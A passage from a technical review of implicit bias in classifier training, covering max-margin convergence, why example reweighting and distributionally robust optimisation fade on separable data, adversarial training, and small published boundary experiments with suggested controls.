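This happens because only the closest points still contribute late in training. For a confidently correct prediction, the slope of the logistic loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m = y\,w\cdot x$. Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When $w$ has length 1, the slope is about 2.7 times as steep for the nearer example. When $w$ has length 10, it is about 22,000 times as steep. Eventually the updates, and therefore $w$, consist almost entirely of the closest points, called support vectors. A separating vector built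 from its own closest points in this way satisfies the optimality conditions of the max-margin problem.

The direction converges very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction typically falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, so the boundary can keep moving long after the loss looks negligible.

The result also depends on training details that the objective does not specify. Soudry and colleagues note that adding an intercept as an extra constant input makes gradient descent minimise $\lVert w\rVert^2 + b^2$, which can select a different boundary from the usual max-margin problem. With a negative example at $-2$ and a positive one at 4, the usual max-margin threshold is the midpoint, 1, but gradient descent converges to 0.5. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the analysis to an intercept with its own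 learning rate. Making that rate ten times the weight's learning rate moves the final threshold in this example back to 1.

The limit also depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent has the same limit as ordinary gradient descent for any batch size, but Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size of each parameter, does not. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, Adam maximises a margin under a measure of distance that depends on the data.

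### Weights that fade with training

The nine negatives at $-1$ and one positive at $+1$ from the Wasserstein section show what happens to example weights. Give the negatives a total weight $q$ and the positive the rest, and train a score $wx+b$ from zero with the exponential loss and very small steps. Let $t$ be the number of steps times the step size. The score times the label is then $u$ for each negative and $v$ for the positive, where

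$$u = \ln(1+2qt), \qquad v = \ln(1+2(1-q)t), \qquad \text{threshold} = \frac{u-v}{u+v}.$$

| Training time $t$ | ERM ($q=0.9$) | Equal class weights ($q=0.5$) | Reversed weights ($q=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.457 | 0 | −0.457 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0 | −0.261 |
| $10^4$ | 0.126 | 0 | −0.126 |
| $10^8$ | 0.061 | 0 | −0.061 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three converge to the max-margin threshold, 0, because the weights only add a constant to the numerator, which approaches $\ln(q/(1-q))$, while the denominator grows without bound. But the ERM threshold would take a training time of about $10^{48}$ to fall to 0.01, so the weights still move this boundary in any practical training run.

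Multiplying an exponential loss by a weight $k$ has the same effect as subtracting $\ln k$ from the score, since $k e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln k)}$. This fixed subtraction matters less as the scores grow. Another explanation, from Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, is that a weight of 3 amounts to including an example three times, and duplicates don't change which line has the largest margin.

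*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* gives the first formal account of why the influence of importance weights faded in earlier experiments. With any fixed weights, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data converges to the max-margin direction.

### A theorem for all reweighting algorithms

In DRO the weights are not fixed, because the adversary revises them as the classifier changes. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, cover this case by defining a broad class of algorithms. At step $t$, an algorithm in the class assigns each example a weight $q_i^{(t)}$, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a gradient step on

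$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\ell(g_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

ERM gives every example the same weight throughout training. Importance weighting that balances $K$ groups gives each example in a group of size $n_k$ the fixed weight $1/(Kn_k)$. In f-divergence DRO, the adversary chooses the weights and updates them during training. At every step, group DRO multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\nu R_k}$, where $R_k$ is the group's current loss and $\nu$ sets the speed of adjustment, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

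The simplest theorem concerns the squared loss, $\frac12(g_\theta(x)-y)^2$, and a linear score $\theta\cdot x$. One step changes the parameters by

$$\theta^{(t+1)}-\theta^{(t)} = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Whatever the weights, this is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The total change from the starting point therefore stays in the span of those inputs, meaning the set of all such sums. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point that the algorithm can reach in this way fits every label exactly. Any reweighting algorithm that drives the training loss to zero must end there.

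For example, let $(1,0,1)$ have label $+1$ and $(0,1,1)$ have label $-1$. Every vector of the form $(1-s,\,-1-s,\,s)$ fits both labels. Gradient descent started from zero can reach only vectors of the form $(a,\,b,\,a+b)$, and the only vector of both forms is $(1,-1,0)$. The weights on the examples affect the path and speed of gradient descent, but not the solution it converges to.

Zhai and colleagues extend this argument to very wide neural networks, which behave during training almost like linear models whose inputs are the network's initial gradients. If every hidden layer has width $h$, the reweighted network's outputs end up within order $h^{-1/4}$ of the ERM network's outputs at any test point in the unit ball.

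The logistic loss needs a different argument because the parameters diverge. Theorem 7 shows that if the weights stay above some positive level in the long run, the training loss goes to zero, and the direction of $\theta$ converges, then the limit is the max-margin direction. Theorem 8 shows that the loss does go to zero and the direction does converge if each example's weight approaches a positive constant and the step size is small enough. Both theorems apply to linear models and require linearly independent inputs, so there must be at least as many input dimensions as examples.

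### Where the theorems stop

Some forms of DRO are not guaranteed to meet the condition on the weights. The CVaR adversary gives some examples zero weight, and an adversary that always puts all its weight on the currently worst group gives the other groups none. Group DRO adjusts its weights gradually, and they settled at positive values in a six-image experiment by Zhai and colleagues, but the theorems do not guarantee this in general.

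The logistic result is harder to extend to neural networks because a wide network resembles a linear model only while its parameters stay near their starting values, and minimising the logistic loss makes them grow without bound. However, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* covers nonlinear networks under separability assumptions and also concludes that the importance weights lose their effect.

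Newer proofs describe how the margin changes in deeper networks trained without reweighting. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, study homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the parameters scales the output by a fixed power of the same factor. Once such a network fits every example, a margin that depends on the algorithm starts to increase, and any limit of training satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising that margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends this type of result to networks without exact scaling, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to two widely used optimisers.

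These conditions are only local, however. The margin problem for a deep network is not convex, and many points may satisfy the conditions. Training with two different sets of example weights could therefore lead to different points, with different boundaries, without contradicting these theorems.

The span argument also weakens outside linear models. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a shallow network trained with the squared loss on high-dimensional random data. Training ends close to the shortest parameter vector that fits the data, which is the solution a linear model trained from zero would reach. The remaining gap depends on the number of examples and the spread of the inputs. They did not weight the examples, so their result does not show whether reweighting would change the gap.

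### Regularisation and early stopping

A penalty on the size of the parameters keeps them finite, and the effect of the weights then lasts however long training continues. In the nine-to-one example, a penalty on $w^2+b^2$ strong enough to leave ERM with an average loss of 0.15 puts the ERM threshold at 0.43, while equal class weights put the threshold at 0. With weaker penalties, the ERM threshold is 0.19 at a loss of 0.005 and 0.09 at a loss of 0.00001.

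Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern for very wide networks trained with any reweighting algorithm in their class and a penalty on the squared distance from the initial parameters. For the squared loss, if the regularised model's training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ (Theorem 6). Regularisation must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before reweighting can make much difference.

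Their result for the logistic loss, Theorem 9, compares the regularised network with the max-margin classifier of its linear approximation. The two predict the same label wherever the size of the max-margin score exceeds

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{-\ln 2\varepsilon}}$$

for some constant $C$. This bound shrinks very slowly. Lowering the training loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces it only from $0.51C$ to $0.28C$. The theorem permits disagreement at inputs with small scores, which are the ones near the boundary, so it gives weaker evidence about boundaries than about confident predictions.

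Stopping training early has a similar effect to regularisation. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compare the parameter vectors that gradient descent passes through with those produced by squared-norm penalties of different strengths. For smooth convex problems, they can pair the vectors so that the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415 and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees, which still allows quite different decision boundaries.

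Wu and colleagues also show that training to the limit can give a worse classifier than stopping early. They study logistic regression with noisy labels and enough dimensions to fit all of them. With a well-chosen stopping time, the classifier's error rate approaches the Bayes error rate as the number of examples grows. For a broad class of such problems, a polynomial number of examples is enough to get close to the Bayes rate, whereas any classifier that fits every noisy label needs exponentially many. The best stopping time depends on the unknown true parameters, so in practice it has to be tuned. Since stopping early helps plain ERM too, comparing early-stopped DRO with fully trained ERM would mix the effect of DRO with the effect of stopping early.

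*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains how weights change the order in which a model learns classes. Its simplified model treats the network's internal representation of each example as freely adjustable and uses the squared loss. Half the classes have $R$ times as many examples as the others. Under ERM, the model takes about $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn to distinguish two rare classes as two common ones, or ten times as long if $R=100$. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency makes the two times equal. Both methods reach the same final fit, but if training stops between the two learning times under ERM, only the reweighted model has learned the rare classes.

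Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks but cite benchmarks where it didn't significantly improve on ERM. Their title is still broader than their theorems, which concern the end of training. Zhai's dissertation, *Contextures* (2025), returns to these results and concludes that reweighting usually does not work as expected, which is also broader than the theorems. Weights can also matter when the model is too small to fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines this setting for retraining only the last layer of a network.

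### Losses that preserve the weights

Logit adjustment changes the scores inside the loss, usually to give rare classes a larger margin. The effect of adding a constant to a class's score fades, as the effect of weights does, because under an exponential tail the two adjustments are nearly the same. The effect of multiplying the score by a constant persists. In the nine-to-one example, if the loss halves the positive's score, gradient descent converges to a threshold of $-1/3$, which is twice as far from the positive as from the negatives. Zhai and colleagues describe the vector-scaling loss, which combines both adjustments, and note that only its multiplicative part affects the limit.

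Wang and colleagues keep ordinary example weights and change the tail of the loss. Their polynomially tailed loss is

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(m)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(m) & m<\beta\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & m\ge\beta,\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the label times the score, $\alpha>0$ sets how quickly the tail falls, and $\beta$ is the point where the tail begins. The left part can be a scaled logistic, exponential or linear loss, as long as the whole function is convex, differentiable and strictly decreasing.

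With this tail, weighting an example's loss acts like rescaling its score. For large $m$ and $\alpha=1$, multiplying the loss by 9 gives about $9/m = 1/(m/9)$, the loss of an example with one ninth of the score. This factor of one ninth stays the same however large the scores become. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that convergence to the max-margin direction extends to many losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not to losses with heavier tails.

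For a linear score on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the direction

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}} \quad\text{subject to } y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i>0 \text{ for all } i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. Every example now influences the limit, in proportion to its weight and more strongly the closer it is. In the nine-to-one example with $\alpha=1$, ERM ends with a threshold of 0.351, equal class weights with 0 and reversed weights with $-0.351$.

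They then analyse this limit for two high-dimensional clusters of unequal size, with a test population split equally between them. If the majority has $\tau$ times as many examples as the minority, giving each minority example a weight of about $\tau^3$ makes an error bound fall towards zero as the sample grows, provided the cluster centres are far enough apart. In the same setting, when the imbalance is heavy, the max-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 1/8.

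A rough calculation explains the cube. In very high dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, and at the limit with $\alpha=1$ each contributes to $\hat\theta_1$ in proportion to the cube root of its weight. A minority example must contribute $\tau$ times as much as a majority example to balance the clusters, so its weight must be $\tau^3$. In the nine-to-one example, the nine negatives are identical rather than nearly perpendicular, and a weight of $9^3$ on the positive pushes the threshold to $-0.62$, well past the midpoint. The right weights therefore depend on both the arrangement of the examples and the class shares.

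### Adversarial training on separable data

Unlike reweighting, moving the inputs can change the limit of training. With a linear score and no intercept, the worst shift of size $c$ lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $c\lVert w\rVert_*$, where $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the dual norm from the Wasserstein section. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that if the shifted data are still separable, gradient descent converges to the direction

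$$\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2=1}\ \Big\{\min_i y_i\, w\cdot x_i - c\lVert w\rVert_*\Big\}.$$

If the adversary's changes are limited by Euclidean distance, the dual norm is 1 for every candidate. Adversarial training then subtracts the same amount from every margin and ends at the ordinary max-margin classifier, as ERM does. If the limit instead applies to each input feature separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which differs between candidates, so the best direction can change.

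*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses an example with two positive points, $(0.5,\,0.25)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Ordinary training converges to the direction $(2,1)$. An adversary that can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 can reduce the first point's second coordinate to zero, and robust training then converges to $(1,0)$, which ignores that coordinate. This rotates the boundary by about 27 degrees. With a limit of 0.1, the boundary rotates by only 6 degrees.

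Even when adversarial and ordinary training have the same limit, adversarial training can approach it much faster. The shifts keep the losses higher, so the weights grow faster. Li and colleagues show that, for an adversary that measures Euclidean distance, the length of $w$ grows roughly like $\ln t/(\gamma-c)$, where $\gamma$ is the largest attainable margin. They choose $c$ very close to $\gamma$, based on a planned number of steps $T$, and this reduces the error in direction to about $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\ln T$ for ordinary training.

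Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove a related speed-up for a fixed budget. Gradient-based adversarial training achieves a margin equal to the budget in a number of steps polynomial in $1/(\gamma-c)$, whereas ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many. The gradient steps are essential, because a learner that instead picks an arbitrary line separating the training data and all the adversarial examples found so far can take a number of rounds exponential in the dimension to reach a given margin.

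These results assume a budget below the largest margin, which a practitioner may not know in advance. If the budget exceeds that margin, no classifier can fit all the shifted data. Li and colleagues show that the robust objective then has a single finite solution, equivalent to ERM with a norm penalty, so the algorithm's implicit bias no longer determines the boundary.

Feng and Paudice remove an earlier restriction to extremely small steps. When the adversary can change each input only by a limited amount, they prove that training with any constant step size converges to the robust max-margin direction, with an error of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ that cannot be improved in general. They also prove that for any budget and any number of steps, some dataset leaves the training loss a fixed amount above its minimum. The limit therefore cannot be used to predict the classifier that a particular training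 run will have produced when it stops.

The choice of algorithm can change the robust limit too. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) replaces gradient descent with methods that measure step length in other norms, and proves that each converges to the robust separator smallest in that method's norm. Rewriting a linear model's weights as differences of squares also changes the solution, even though the model can still represent the same boundaries.

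## Small experiments in which the boundary can be drawn

A plot can show every prediction of a classifier with only two inputs, so readers can see whether changing the training objective moved the boundary. The published plots mostly agree with the proofs. Example weights stop affecting the boundary once a model fits all its training data and has trained for long enough, but they still affect it if the model can't fit the data. The plots that compare ERM with Wasserstein DRO are harder to interpret, because some of the comparisons change more than the objective. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, warns that intuition from such plots doesn't necessarily carry over to real datasets.

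### Fixed class weights on separable data

Byrd and Lipton started this line of experiments with *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). They used the simplest kind of reweighting, a fixed weight for each class, rather than DRO, and followed the boundary during training.

One experiment used 512 positive examples drawn from a truncated normal distribution in the plane, and 512 negative examples made by rotating and shifting copies of them so that a straight line could separate the two classes. A logistic regression and a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units were each trained for 10,000 passes through the data, in batches of eight. Early in training, down-weighting a class clearly moved both boundaries. By the end, models trained with very different class weights had reached similar boundaries, as the max-margin theorem predicts for the linear model.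 More extreme weights took longer to lose their influence.

With a squared-norm penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, both models still gave the down-weighted class less of the plane at the end of training. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, had no such effect. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to the penalty stopping the weights from growing, which dropout doesn't do.

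Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment with class weights of 10:1, 1:1 and 1:10. All their boundaries also ended at the max-margin line, but the penalty made little difference. They suggest that the data were too simple for regularisation to matter, though the step sizes could also explain this.

As before, let training time be the number of steps times the step size. Both experiments take 128 steps per epoch, or 1.28 million steps in 10,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton's step size of 0.045 gives a training time of 57,600. Vo and Truong's, about 0.0001, gives only 128. (Their text mentions 100,000 epochs, which would give 1,280, but their plots stop at 10,000.)

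A two-point version shows how much this could matter. Put a negative example at $-1$ with weight $q=10/11$ and a positive one at $+1$ with weight $1/11$, and train a score $wx+b$ from zero with the logistic loss. Let $u$ and $v$ be the label times the score for the negative and the positive. Then

$$u+e^u = 1+2qt, \qquad v+e^v = 1+2(1-q)t, \qquad \text{threshold}=\frac{u-v}{u+v}.$$

With an added penalty that shrinks $w$ and $b$ at a rate of 0.001 per unit of training time, training settles where $u(1+e^u)=2000q$ and $v(1+e^v)=2000(1-q)$. This puts the threshold at 0.20.

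| Training time | Threshold without penalty | Threshold with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1,280 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 57,600 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

At a training time of 128 the penalty has barely begun to act, and because it shrinks $w$ and $b$ in the same proportion, it has no direct effect on the threshold. By 57,600 it nearly doubles the threshold's distance from the max-margin value, 0. Both papers' reported results are therefore plausible, whichever epoch count is right for the second. This is only a rough guide, because the real data are clouds, not two points, and Vo and Truong state a penalty coefficient only for their image experiments. Judging by these numbers, "converged" in these plots also seems to mean "too close to see the difference". If the gap between the clouds is narrow, a boundary more than a quarter of the way from the midline to the nearest point may look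 as if it lies on the midline.

### Two moons

The two-moons dataset consists of two interlocking crescents, one per class. A curve can separate them but a straight line can't, so researchers can use the same data to test both a model that fits every example and one that doesn't.

Vo and Truong generated 1,024 points, half in each of two crescent-shaped classes, and split them into training and test sets. After 10,000 epochs, the logistic regression boundary still depended on the weights. With weights of 10:1, it classified nearly all the positives correctly but misclassified more negatives, and with 1:10 it did the reverse. The network separated the crescents completely under all three weightings, and its final boundary didn't depend on the weights. Five repeat runs started from very different states, but runs with the same weights soon became similar. This is probably the clearest published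 illustration of the difference between a model family that is too simple for the data and an interpolating model.

In their next experiment, they removed most of one class from the training set, leaving a ratio of 10:1 or 1:10, and compared unweighted training with weights that restored the balance. This time the weights still helped the network after 10,000 epochs. The weighted network separated the test set almost perfectly, while the unweighted one made mistakes on the rare class.

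A weight of 10 is equivalent to including an example ten times, so it is odd that the network was sensitive to the class sizes but not to the weights. The unweighted network may not have finished training. Removing examples from a class also leaves fewer steps per epoch, so these runs were shorter than the balanced ones if the other settings were the same. Alternatively, the few remaining points may outline their crescent poorly, but then weights alone shouldn't have repaired the boundary in the long run. Longer runs would show which explanation is right. Byrd and Lipton also published plots for two moons and for overlapping normal clouds, but their text doesn't discuss the results.

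### Six images and a linear model

Zhai and colleagues checked their theorem on reweighting algorithms with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model was linear in the 784 pixels, so its boundary has too many dimensions to draw. But comparing weight vectors is a stricter test than comparing plots, because two linear models with the same weights agree on every possible image.

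With the squared loss, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reduced the training loss to zero and reached the same weight vector, of length about 0.63. A penalty of strength 0.1 didn't visibly change this. With a strength of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods reached different weights.

To see why the strength matters so much, suppose the six images were perpendicular to one another and each had a squared length of 100. An example with weight $q$ would then get a score of

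$$\frac{100q}{100q+\mu}\times\text{label},$$

where $\mu$ is the penalty strength. ERM sets $q=1/6$ for every image, while importance weighting sets it to $1/2$ for the one and $1/10$ for each zero. At $\mu=0.1$, every score is within 1% of its label under both methods. At $\mu=10$, ERM gives every image a score of size 0.63, whereas importance weighting gives the one 0.83 and the zeros 0.50. (Real images of the same digit overlap heavily, so the actual scores would differ.)

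After 10 million epochs with the logistic loss, the directions of the reweighted models were still about 0.06 from that of the ERM model, an angle of roughly 3.4 degrees. They should have kept converging, but the loss had become so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and training stopped. With the polynomially tailed loss of Wang and colleagues, the distance passed 0.22, or about 13 degrees, and was still growing. This fits the proof that such a loss preserves the influence of the weights.

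### A chi-squared adversary and two groups

*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) is mostly about populations that react to the classifier, but one experiment compares ERM with chi-squared DRO on a fixed population. In chi-squared DRO, the adversary can weight every example separately.

The population has two groups, A and B, and every member has two features. Each feature is normally distributed with variance 0.1 and a mean of 1 in group A and 0.7 in group B. A member is positive if the sum of the two features exceeds the group's average sum, which is 2 in A and 1.4 in B. The model's input does not include group membership. If a member of A and a member of B have the same features, and these sum to 1.7, the member of A is negative and the member of B is positive, so the model must misclassify one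 of them.

Peet-Pare and colleagues trained logistic regression on 10,000 points for 15,000 epochs. Their version of DRO minimises the average of $\max(0,\ell-\eta)^2$, with the cutoff $\eta$ fixed at 0.56. An example adds to this average only if the model gives its true label a probability below $e^{-0.56}$, about 57%.

The sum of the two features has variance 0.2 in each group, so if the model weights them equally, each reported accuracy implies a position for the boundary. The estimates from the two groups agree to within 0.06, and the table gives their average.

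| Share of A / B | ERM accuracy, A / B | DRO accuracy, A / B | ERM threshold | DRO threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 79.7% / 70.1% | 66.5% / 86.9% | 1.77 | 1.56 |
| 80% / 20% | 90.7% / 65.2% | 75.1% / 74.4% | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 95% / 5% | 96.6% / 59.2% | 78.0% / 76.6% | 1.98 | 1.71 |

The boundary moved towards the minority's own threshold in all three populations. At 80/20 it moved to 1.7, where the two groups have equal accuracy, but Peet-Pare and colleagues had chosen the cutoff to achieve that. They acknowledge that using group labels to tune DRO largely defeats its purpose of working without them. At 60/40 the same cutoff moved the boundary past 1.7, and accuracy became lower for the majority than for the minority.

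This result is consistent with Hu and colleagues' theorem that reweighting single examples leads back to the Bayes classifier, because a linear score is too simple for this population. The true log-odds jump at sums of 1.4 and 2, which a straight line cannot reproduce. At 80/20, members of A outnumber members of B at every sum between 1.4 and 2, so the Bayes classifier puts the threshold at 2 and has an error rate of 8.2%, compared with 14.4% for the ERM model in the table.

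With an unrestricted score, both ERM and this version of DRO would choose the threshold 2, and group B's accuracy would be 59%. (The theorem's condition about zero weights is met because, wherever the two groups disagree, the less likely label has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which is above the cutoff.) The more even accuracy therefore comes from combining DRO with a restricted model, and it could disappear with a more flexible one.

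### Clusters and moons under a Wasserstein adversary

Several examples of Wasserstein DRO come from skwdro, a Python library. It minimises a smoothed version of the robust objective (Vincent, Azizian and colleagues, *skwdro*, 2024), so its boundaries may differ from those of the exact solution.

Vincent's (2025) slides, *Solving Wasserstein distributionally robust classification by regularization*, compare radii of 0.00001 and 1 for logistic regression on two separable clusters. The larger radius gave a wider margin and a 78% lower test loss. skwdro's *Logistic regression* code makes the same comparison on 50 training points.

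The wider margin at the larger radius is puzzling. If the transport cost is plain distance, DRO adds a norm penalty, and on separable data the solution approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero. No larger radius can give a wider margin than that classifier's, measured as the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. Perhaps the small-radius run stopped early, or "margin" here means the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary, which widens whenever the scores shrink.

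A second example, skwdro's *Spatial perturbations and logistic regression*, tests a shift in the population using two clusters centred at $(-4,-4)$ and $(4,4)$. In the training data the first cluster is narrow and the second is wide, and in the test data the widths are swapped. The radius, measured in squared distance, is 0 for ERM and 32 for DRO.

| Standard deviations in training | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, DRO |
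|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 5 | 95% | 85% |
| 1 and 5 | 81% | 90% |

Changing a cluster's standard deviation from 1 to 5 in two dimensions moves each point an average squared distance of $2\times(5-1)^2=32$, so the radius exactly covers the shift in the second dataset. The corresponding figure for the first dataset is only $2\times2.5^2=12.5$. DRO helped on the second dataset, but it hurt on the first, where the radius was about two and a half times too large.

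This example does not illustrate the choice of a radius well, because 32 is also the squared distance from each centre to the origin. The same budget therefore lets the adversary move both clusters onto the origin. No linear score can then achieve an average loss below $\ln 2\approx0.693$, which is the loss of a score of zero everywhere. The nine-to-one example collapsed in the same way at a radius of 0.2.

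Another build of skwdro's *Spatial perturbations and logistic regression* prints 0.693 and 0.691 for the two robust models. The page doesn't label these numbers, but they are consistent with scores near zero, which would give about that loss on any data. The boundary of such a model would be fragile, because when the weights are tiny, a tiny change in the intercept moves the line a long way. The accuracies and F1 scores on the first page imply that the robust model's errors fell mainly on one cluster in the first dataset and on the other cluster in the second.

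For two moons, skwdro's *Robustify a neural-net on spatial perturbations of the “moons” non-convex dataset* trains the same small network on 75 points, once with a radius of 0 and once with 0.2, again with different noise at test time. It plots the boundaries but gives no accuracies. In his slides, Vincent reports a 39% lower test loss in a similar experiment and attributes it to a more conservative model. Lower confidence could produce such a drop without changing any prediction.

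The skwdro documentation also has an example that calculates the robust loss of a fixed ERM model on two clusters. The example does not train a robust classifier, so it can show a change only in the reported risk.

### Which boundaries moved

| Experiment | Adversary or weights | Fits every training example? | Did the boundary move? | Related proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd and Lipton, separable data | Fixed class weights | Yes | Early in training only | Max-margin limit |
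| The same, with a norm penalty | Fixed class weights | Not stated | Yes | Regularisation preserves weights |
| Vo and Truong, moons, logistic regression | Fixed class weights | No | Yes | Weights matter in a restricted family |
| The same, network | Fixed class weights | Yes | Early in training only | None exact; resembles the max-margin limit |
| The same, network, 10:1 class sizes | Weights that restore balance | Not stated for the unweighted run | Yes, at 10,000 epochs | None; possibly unfinished training |
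| Zhai and colleagues, squared loss | Importance weights, group DRO | Yes | No | Span argument |
| The same, penalty of 10 | Importance weights, group DRO | No | Weight vectors differed | Regularisation must worsen the fit |
| Peet-Pare and colleagues | Chi-squared DRO | No | Yes | Weights matter in a restricted family |
| skwdro, shifted clusters | Wasserstein DRO | Not stated | Yes | Collapse at a large radius |
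| skwdro, moons | Wasserstein DRO | Not stated | Plotted, not measured | None exact for networks |

None of these runs uses an adversary that can move every input by a fixed distance. The two-point example from Feng and Paudice does, and it is easy to check by hand.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The two models should differ only in their objective, but in skwdro's *Simple Neural Network*, the ERM network has 10 units in each of its two hidden layers and the robust network has 100. The ERM network therefore has 151 parameters and the robust network has 10,501, so a difference between their boundaries could come from network size. The code also builds its "test" set from the training points, so the test plots can't show overfitting.

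In a reweighting experiment, the ERM and DRO models should have the same regularisation penalty. A Wasserstein experiment with a linear model also needs ERM models trained with a norm penalty at a range of strengths, to check whether any of them reproduces the DRO boundary.

Testing a single radius is rarely enough. Peet-Pare and colleagues' cutoff balanced the groups in one population and overshot in another, and the skwdro radius was large enough to merge the clusters. Plotting the boundary's position against the radius, from zero up to the point where the boundary disappears, would be more informative. Anyone claiming an improvement should choose the radius without looking at the test data, and without group labels if the method is meant to work without them.

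Small datasets also vary a lot from one draw to the next. The skwdro moons example has 25 test points, so each one accounts for four percentage points of accuracy. Repeating a run with new starting weights, as Vo and Truong did, measures only the variation due to training. Measuring the variation between datasets requires drawing new data, which would be especially useful for the shifted-cluster example.

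A claim about the limit of training requires evidence that training reached that limit. The number of epochs isn't enough, since 10,000 epochs meant a training time of 128 in one experiment and 57,600 in another. On separable data, the experimenter can compute the max-margin line separately and report the angle and offset between it and the trained boundary. On other data, they can check that rounding hasn't stopped the updates, then double the training time and confirm that the boundary doesn't move.

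Finally, the experimenter should measure the boundary itself. In two dimensions, they can do this easily by laying a fine grid over the plane and counting the points where ERM and DRO predict different classes. Two ERM runs with different seeds will also disagree at some points, so only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that the objective moved the boundary.

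## Tests that remove, relabel or move one training point

A classifier can keep its predictions when test inputs are altered and still depend heavily on a single training example. Sensitivity to a test input is a property of one trained classifier and depends on how far the input lies from the boundary. Measuring sensitivity to a training example requires training twice, on datasets that differ only in that example, and comparing the two boundaries.

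A max-margin classifier can tolerate large shifts in its inputs at test time and still be sensitive to a change in one training point. In one dimension, its threshold is the midpoint between the closest negative and the closest positive. This maximises the smallest distance from any training point to the threshold, so the classifier tolerates the largest possible shift of those points at test time. But moving the closest positive by 0.4 before training moves the threshold by 0.2, however many other examples there are. With a threshold at the midpoint between the averages of two classes of 1,000 examples each, the same move would shift it by only 0.0002.

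### A stray point near the other class

The best case for the claim that robust training makes the boundary depend less on single points comes from Wasserstein DRO with the hinge loss. Put ten negatives at $-1$, nine positives at $+1$ and one stray positive at $-0.8$. If the adversary can't change labels, DRO is ERM with the penalty $\rho w$, as the earlier derivation showed. For any $w$ between 1 and 10, the best intercept is $b=w-1$. Only the stray point then has a loss, $2-0.2w$, and the objective is

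$$0.1+(\rho-0.01)\,w.$$

Fitting the stray point requires $w=10$, because the score has to climb from $-1$ to $+1$ over a distance of 0.2. Below a radius of 0.01, the reduction in loss from fitting it exceeds the added penalty, and the boundary is at $-0.9$. Above 0.01, the solution is $w=1$ and $b=0$, which puts the boundary at 0, where it would be without the stray point. It stays there until the weight drops to zero at a radius of 0.91.

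| Radius | Stray point at −0.8 | Stray point removed | Stray point relabelled negative | Stray point moved to −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | −10.5, reversed |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −10.5, reversed |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

At a radius of 0.5, deleting or relabelling the stray point does not move the boundary. At 0.005, deleting it moves the boundary by 0.9, while deleting any of the other 19 examples has no effect. The average effect of a deletion is therefore 0.045, so reporting only the average could easily hide the stray point's influence.

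The drawback of this protection is that the penalty affects a rare but genuine example in the same way as a recording error. In the nine-to-one example, the only positive point lost its influence at a radius of 0.2.

### A stray point far from the data

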